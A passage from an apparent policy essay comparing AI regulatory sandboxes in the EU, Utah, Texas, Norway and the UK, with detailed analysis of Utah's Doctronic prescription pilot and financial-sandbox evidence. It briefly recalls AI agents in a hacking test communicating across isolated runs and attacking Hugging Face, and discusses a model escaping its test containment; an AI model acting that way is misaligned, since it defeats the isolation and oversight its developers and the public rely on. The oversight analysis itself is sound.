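Countries could also compete to offer the easiest sandbox. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that authorities have uneven resources and that companies may choose the more lenient ones. Participation is meant to have the same legal effect throughout the EU, so a favourable report from the least careful authority could help a company in every other EU country.

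### Agreeing to stop before anything goes wrong

In most of the incidents described so far, officials first heard from the company after the damage was done. A sandbox authority already has a contact at the company and knows how the system normally behaves. It can also withdraw a permission it granted, as California did with Cruise.

A sandbox plan might have changed what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. The company's hacking test was supposed to isolate agents in different runs from each other, so a plan for it would probably have listed messages between runs as a reason to stop. The responders who found the message board would then have had no authority to let the test continue.

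But OpenAI had no obvious reason to apply to a sandbox. European sandboxes mainly help companies that want to put a system on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model. The process is also slow for frontier development. If OpenAI had applied on 7 May, the day the training run began, an authority that took the full three months would have replied on 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. To use a sandbox for tests like this one, a company would need standing approval for a class of experiments, with the same stop conditions each time.

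### Europe's timetable

The July amendment gave each EU country until 2 August 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to have at least one AI sandbox running. A country can share a sandbox with others or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Small firms would have priority there.

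The Commission still has to set common rules on who can enter, how authorities monitor and end a project, and what terms apply. It published a draft in December 2025, and the EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, commented on it in March. In mid-July, Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) still listed the adoption of the rules and the opening of working sandboxes outside Spain as developments to watch for. The amendment has since required the rules to cover governance too, including cooperation between national authorities, so the December draft may need changes.

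The new dates leave companies little time. A company that applies on the day of the deadline and waits three months gets its answer in early November 2027, a month before the main duties for systems such as hiring software begin. Until those duties begin, companies have few duties to breach, so protection from fines under the Act is of little use, and a company that enters early would do so mainly for the advice.

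The EU is also trying to coordinate sandboxes for products other than AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on 4 December member states agreed on common principles, including procedures to suspend or end experiments that could cause harm. The principles aren't binding, but Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that they could help simplify regulation from the bottom up.

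### Waiving the rules, or explaining them

The European scheme mostly leaves the law in place and removes the fine, while American schemes waive the rules themselves. Texas's scheme, part of a state AI law that took effect in January 2026, lets approved companies test systems without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. Participants report every quarter, and the state's attorney general can't prosecute them for breaking a waived rule. The AI law's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply.

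Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. A company would ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or change a federal regulation that hindered it, and the agency responsible for that regulation would assess the risks. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Since 2020, Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox that mainly gives advice. Its staff work through a project's legal problems with the company or public body and publish their conclusions, but they don't exempt anyone from the law. In one early project, Norway's welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, and the sandbox team questioned whether the agency had clear legal authority to train a model on old case files.

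| Scheme | What the company gets | Who decides | Duration | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Guidance, and no fines under the AI Act if it follows the plan in good faith | National authority or the AI Office | Set in the plan | The authority suspends the test or removes the company |
| Utah | Waiver of named state rules | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | 12 months in the case below, with one extension | The office or the company ends the agreement |
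| Texas | Waiver of some state rules | Department of Information Resources | Up to 36 months, with extensions | The state removes a system that endangers the public |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waiver or change of federal rules | White House science office, with the agency concerned | Two years, renewable up to ten | The government revokes the waiver |
| Norway | Advice | Data protection authority | Usually some months | There is no waiver to withdraw |

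A waiver exposes the public to something the law would otherwise forbid, so it needs much closer supervision than advice does. It also gives the supervisor more power, because the activity becomes illegal again as soon as the waiver ends. A Norwegian company that ignores the advice it receives has no waiver to lose, so the authority has to rely on ordinary enforcement.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

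Utah gives a detailed example of graded permission, in which a company gets more freedom as its test proceeds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a signed contract, despite its title. It allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew prescriptions using AI. The parties signed the 12-month contract in October 2025, and it became widely known in January 2026.

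The state's licensing division agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Other laws still apply, and a patient who is harmed can sue Doctronic.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy network's records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If nothing looks wrong, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. National Law Review counts 192 medicines on the approved list, which excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The system has to pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

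The contract relaxes doctors' review in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often doctors agree, and whether prescriptions arrive |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
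| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patients' satisfaction and speed |

The contract sets no minimum score for any of these measures. Under its terms, the AI starts issuing renewals without prior review after its 250th patient, however often the doctors disagreed with it. The state can impose further safeguards at any time, but it would have to decide on them during the test, when it could have agreed them beforehand. The contract could have kept the pilot in the first stage until doctors had agreed with, say, 98% of the last 500 recommendations, and returned it there if agreement later fell.

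The number 250 is also small. If the AI approves a dangerous renewal once in 1,000 patients, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 will include no dangerous renewals. The approved list ranges from vitamin D to blood thinners. If only 2% of patients take blood thinners, doctors would see about five of them before the AI began renewing those medicines alone. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The contract covers at least nine classes, so doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals. This rule is much better and should be in the contract.

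The third stage provides a weaker check. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, doctors who review a random 5% of all renewals have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten dangerous ones. Reviewing 10% raises that chance to 65%. They would do better to review more renewals of high-risk medicines and fewer of vitamins.

### Who can stop the prescriptions

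Either Utah's AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't good enough. Ending the agreement doesn't switch the system off, but any further prescription renewals could be prosecuted as unlicensed practice.

The contract lists no events that would automatically stop the pilot. Doctronic must tell the office about complaints and any harm to a patient's health that it learns of, but the contract sets no deadline, so Doctronic could argue that its monthly report was soon enough, even for a death. A rule requiring Doctronic to pause all renewals of the medicine involved in a serious injury, and to phone the state the same day, would have been a small burden on the company.

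The Utah Medical Board has no power to end the agreement. In April 2026, it objected that nobody had consulted it and argued that every refill needs a clinician to consider doses, side effects and interactions (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that doctors were approving every renewal in the first stage, and promised to involve the board more. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that doctors were still checking each renewal, but opposed the plan to drop that check later.

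So the people who know most about prescribing can only advise, as was true of the engineers who warned against launching Challenger. The office that can stop the pilot belongs to the department that announced the pilot in a release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The contract includes a disclaimer that the state isn't endorsing the product, but officials may find it harder to end a project they have publicly celebrated. Utah could at least let the medical board pause the pilot while the office considers the board's objection.

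Federal regulators could also intervene, since Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### The pilot's first year

About three months after the tool went live, the state published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its doctors and the AI disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot was helping patients.

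The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the AI should have access to a patient's existing medical records before it renews a prescription. Without them, the AI depends heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to mention.

Results for the first five months also came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. This means that in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have issued a renewal that a doctor opposed. In the second stage, doctors review renewals after the pharmacy has received them. At the same rates, they would disagree with about 65 renewals among 1,000 patients. Many of those disagreements might be harmless, but a doctor who finds a harmful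 renewal has to reach the patient before the patient takes the pills. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the state has begun an independent check of their work.

The pilot was still in its first stage then. If the contract's limit of 250 patients applied, Doctronic had been serving fewer than 50 a month, and at that pace the next 1,000 would take at least 20 months. Because of the slow start, doctors were still approving every renewal, which is reassuring for patients, but the pilot had not yet tested what it was designed to test.

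*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the scheme as active on 12 October. The original 12-month term ended later that month. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year if it applied at least 30 days before the term ended. Without an extension, the AI's renewals would again count as unlicensed practice.

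## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

Doctronic has started too slowly to show whether supervised testing makes an AI system safer. Financial regulators have run sandboxes for ten years, and their record offers fairly good evidence of what companies gain from taking part but much less evidence of what the public gains.

### Ten years of evidence from finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first large sandbox in June 2016. Companies try a new product on a limited number of real customers for about six months, with a case officer who helps them design the test and understand the rules. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of companies. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those 50 had tested a product or were testing one. About a third of the companies that tested in the first group changed their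 business model significantly before a wider launch.

As a safeguard, qualified advisers checked the software's recommendations in most tests of automated financial advice. One company promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans. Every company also needed a plan for ending its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

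Only one company used its exit plan, and it did so because too few customers signed up. The FCA did not report stopping any test to protect customers. The safeguards may have worked, but 41 tests are too few to tell. Even if the sandbox made no difference and one in 50 new financial products seriously harmed customers, 41 tests would have a 44% chance of including no such product.

The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reported that companies using its innovation services got their authorisation about 40% faster than usual. Start-ups from the first sandbox group had raised £135 million, and about 80% of companies that had successfully tested were still operating, though this figure leaves out companies that never finished a test. The FCA also had no comparison group, but it planned to collect better data for one.

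In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied 56 companies that entered the FCA's sandbox in five groups between 2016 and 2019. They compared companies already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. After entry, a company raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000, over the next two years. Its chance of raising money in any given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret, because companies raised nothing in most quarters and a percentage increase from zero has no clear meaning.

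The economists also matched 54 of the companies with 158 similar ones that never entered, and again found an increase of about 15%. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox companies were still operating, against 60% of the others, a gap of about eight companies. Cornelli and colleagues caution that entry wasn't random. The FCA picks companies with promising ideas and doesn't publish the names of those it rejects, so nobody outside the FCA can compare companies that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed.

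These results all concern money, speed and survival, and a product that cheats its customers could do well on all three. To find out whether the sandbox prevented harm, the FCA would have to compare complaints and losses from sandbox products with those from similar products launched outside it. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to measure the effect on consumers.

### What the AI sandboxes found

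The AI schemes are newer and much smaller:

| Scheme | Participants | What they worked on | Effect on rules so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025–26 | 44 applied, 12 took part, 11 finished | Preparing high-risk systems for the AI Act | 16 non-binding guides; a bill that allows more sandboxes |
| UK AI Airlock pilot, 2024–25 | 40 applied, 5 took part, 4 finished | Invented answers, artificial test data, explanations, monitoring in hospitals | Recommendations for guidance |
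| UK AI Airlock, second phase, 2025–26 | 51 applied, 7 took part | Systems that stray from their purpose, planned updates, diagnostic tests | More recommendations; draft regulations on planned updates |
| Norway, since 2020 | A few at a time, with four projects in the fifth round | Privacy problems in new AI and other digital products | Published advice; suggestions to a ministry |

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026) describes three phases, in which companies learned their duties under the AI Act, adapted their systems and then checked that the systems complied. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), describes the support as training and advice, so the sandbox seems to have been more like a compliance course than a trial on the public. The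 ministry did not say which faults the companies found, whether officials stopped anything, or why one system did not finish.

The Spanish pilot's main product was its set of guides, which the OECD lists as non-binding. In May 2026, the Spanish government approved a bill to let other authorities open sandboxes in the sectors they supervise. The pilot has therefore influenced the rules on sandboxes more visibly than the rules on AI. Few other countries have got as far. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), counted five member states setting up sandboxes, four intending to and 16 with no announced plans.

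The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published the most detailed findings. It uses its sandbox, the AI Airlock, to learn where medical device rules don't fit AI, and doesn't clear products for sale through it. In the pilot's real-world tests, software could run alongside normal care, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) reports that AutoMedica's system, which looks up official clinical guidelines before answering, made up no information in reply to 436 medical questions, while a baseline model made up information 23 times. A system with a true error rate of about 1 in 145 would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of this size. In the same pilot, another company, Newton's Tree, monitored the use of AI on 180 reports at two hospitals and found that clinicians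 at one of them were relying on the AI too much, partly because of fatigue and time pressure.

The MHRA's staff did not examine the companies' technical files or test data. In a project with Philips, the dataset used for the test reports had also been used to train the model, which can make a model look better than it is. The MHRA acknowledges both problems and points out that it wanted to explore regulatory questions, not certify products. But a sandbox that works this way has the same weakness as an incident report, because officials learn mostly what the company tells them.

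The second phase included TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. It is meant to record what was said, not to help with diagnosis. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found that about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of going beyond that purpose when the tool had no active safeguards, compared with 20% when it did. One safeguard, designed to block attempts to manipulate the tool, worked well in simulated tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it.

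Four of the seven participants did not test their products this way and only took part in simulation workshops, where experts discussed how the rules would apply.

One of the other three was an NHS tool that summarises patients' records at discharge. Its team wrote a plan for future updates that sets out which changes are allowed, what evidence each needs and how to roll it back. An update can't go ahead if it misses a threshold, such as the one for invented content. While the MHRA was writing its report, draft regulations appeared that would give such plans a legal basis for higher-risk devices. The sandbox gave officials a worked example, but it doesn't fully explain the draft regulations, since the MHRA had already published principles for these plans.

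Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, advises a handful of companies and in return asks them for full openness about the legal assessments. DataGuidance's *Norway* notes that generative AI was the common theme of the fifth round, in December 2023, although the authority hadn't planned it. In a later project, the company Stø worked through the legal questions raised by a new system to prevent misuse of BankID, an electronic identity service. Datatilsynet used that experience to advise a ministry on changes to the rules, though the ministry may not act on the advice.

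More evidence is coming. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) describes a pilot that three German authorities ran, and eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026) describes one that Swedish public agencies ran. In the Netherlands, van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues are checking a proposed sandbox procedure against 46 cases, about twice as many as Spain and the AI Airlock have handled together (*Evaluating an AI Act Regulatory Sandbox Framework Against Pilot Cases*).

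### Do sandboxes teach regulators and catch faults?

Nabil (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* that well-designed sandboxes can help governments build AI rules step by step from evidence. The AI Airlock supports part of this claim. Its staff learned that simulated attacks can be a poor guide to ordinary use, and that doctors may check an AI's work less carefully as they come to trust it, which the staff were unlikely to learn from application forms.

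Turning the lessons into rules takes longer. The research agency Woodnewton, which evaluated the second phase for the MHRA, found that participants liked the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Two years after the pilot began, much of its output still consisted of recommendations.

There is some evidence that sandboxes catch faults early, but not much. The over-reliance at one hospital and the straying notes were both worth catching. But participants in the pilot told evaluators from the University of Nottingham that they would have expected to do much of this testing at some point anyway, so the sandbox mainly led them to do it earlier. That could still prevent injuries if the companies would otherwise have tested after the product went on sale, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

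The regulators also chose most of the evaluators. The FCA assessed itself, the MHRA commissioned both of its evaluations, and Datatilsynet commissioned Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynet sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023). The MHRA's evaluators relied heavily on interviews and surveys, which are good at showing whether a programme runs smoothly but can't show what would have happened without it.

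### Easy cases, favoured companies and small numbers

Sandboxes tend to select capable companies, which partly supports critics who say they select easy cases. The AI Airlock favoured applicants that already had data and a place to test, and the Nottingham evaluators found that the companies it chose had already thought hard about their regulatory problem. The FCA wants applicants to be ready to test, and start-ups that hoped to underwrite insurance often couldn't meet its entry conditions. Careless companies with poor data are therefore less likely to get in, even though they are more likely to hurt someone. But the regulatory questions weren't easy, because the MHRA deliberately chose problems that its existing rules did not settle.

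The charge that sandboxes favour insiders is weaker than it looks, at least in finance. Cornelli and colleagues found that smaller and younger companies gained the most, and that companies gained less if their chief executive already knew financial law, which suggests that insiders needed the help less. Any unfairness is more likely to fall on the roughly two-thirds of applicants that the FCA turned away. If investors treat admission as a stamp of approval, an official's choice can direct money to one company over an equally good rival.

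A supervisor can also grow too close to the companies it advises. *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications* (Dresner and Linkomies) reports that Norway's authority planned no corrective measures against participants during their projects. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) examines how the Norwegian regulator handles being both adviser and supervisor. Companies will probably be more candid with a regulator that acts as a partner, but that regulator may be slower to find fault with them. In the AI Airlock pilot, one participant described the Airlock team and its committee as a "firewall" between the companies and those who needed to remain independent. A regulator could go further and bar anyone who advised a company from later approving its product.

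Whether a sandbox weakens the public's protection depends on its design. Patients faced little risk in the AI Airlock's hospital tests because nobody acted on the output. The FCA can waive some of its rules, but it added safeguards that it doesn't require for ordinary products. Utah waived a rule without setting the score at which doctors could stop checking every renewal, so the criticism is stronger there.

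The hardest problem is scale. The AI Airlock admitted 12 companies in two years. The MHRA now has £3.6 million for the next three years, or about £170,000 per company if it takes seven a year. At that rate, supervising 1,000 systems would cost about £170 million. A sandbox can therefore reach most companies only through what it publishes, which adds to the value of Norway's insistence on openness. The UK is adding specialist rounds, including one on mental health that opened to applicants on 23 November, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. These will still admit only a small share of developers.

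### Could a sandbox supervise frontier models?

Existing sandboxes suit products with one purpose and a few hundred users, whereas a frontier model has many purposes and far more users. Officials can judge whether a triage tool is doing its job, but they can't list everything a general-purpose model should and shouldn't do. Even TORTUS, which has a narrow purpose, often operated outside it.

Utah's small first stage could easily miss a rare harm that would affect many people in a larger service. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000. In a sandbox with 10,000 users, there would be a 90% chance that no one was harmed, but the same model would harm about 5,000 people in a service with 500 million users. The same sandbox would be much better for finding common faults, such as the flattery that OpenAI's release tests missed in 2025.

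The nearest official proposal is for medicine. In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended that new medical AI models start with the equivalent of a learner driver's "L-plates". Under this proposal, described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), companies would first deploy a model under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation only after it had performed safely in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in service. The government has promised a formal response.

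A regulatory sandbox for frontier models could begin before release, because no customer ever used the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the first stage, the developer would run the model only in an isolated test environment, and officials could read the logs and order a pause. In the second, a few thousand users might get access to the model, but without the tools that let it act as an agent. General release would come last. The developer and the officials would agree beforehand on the results needed to move up a stage and the results that would send the model back.

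Developers would need a reason to take part. American developers don't need a licence to train or release a model, so officials have little to waive. Compulsory supervision would remove the need for an incentive, but it would amount to licensing and require a law. In Europe, protection from large fines is a stronger incentive, at least for models that a company plans to sell there.

Testing adds delay, as does the wait for admission in Europe. The AI Airlock's second phase gave participants about six months, and its technical experts thought testing should take six to twelve. A frontier developer may release several models in a year. Officials could supervise continuously from inside the company, as embedded evaluators do, but they would need far more expertise and computing power than any of these sandboxes has had. They would also need the evidence that the MHRA did without. If they couldn't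 examine the test data and logs themselves, they would have to rely on the developer's description of its model.

The risk of regulatory capture is also greater because there are so few frontier developers. The FCA had admitted 118 companies by 2019 and could lose any one without much embarrassment, but a supervisor with five companies would depend on all five for its access and reputation. Customers might also take its involvement as a promise that a model is safe, as investors may have done with the FCA's choices. Openness could reduce both risks, but Norway's bargain would be hard to reach with developers that keep details of their training and safeguards secret.

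Staged release also assumes that the early stages are safe enough to learn from. That is reasonable if the likely fault is a bad summary or a flattering answer, because staff can correct it before many people see it. It is much less reasonable if a model might escape from the isolated test environment, because the first failure could then cause serious harm. Officials would have to be satisfied that the containment for such a model was adequate before the first stage began, and no regulatory sandbox has yet shown that its staff could judge this.
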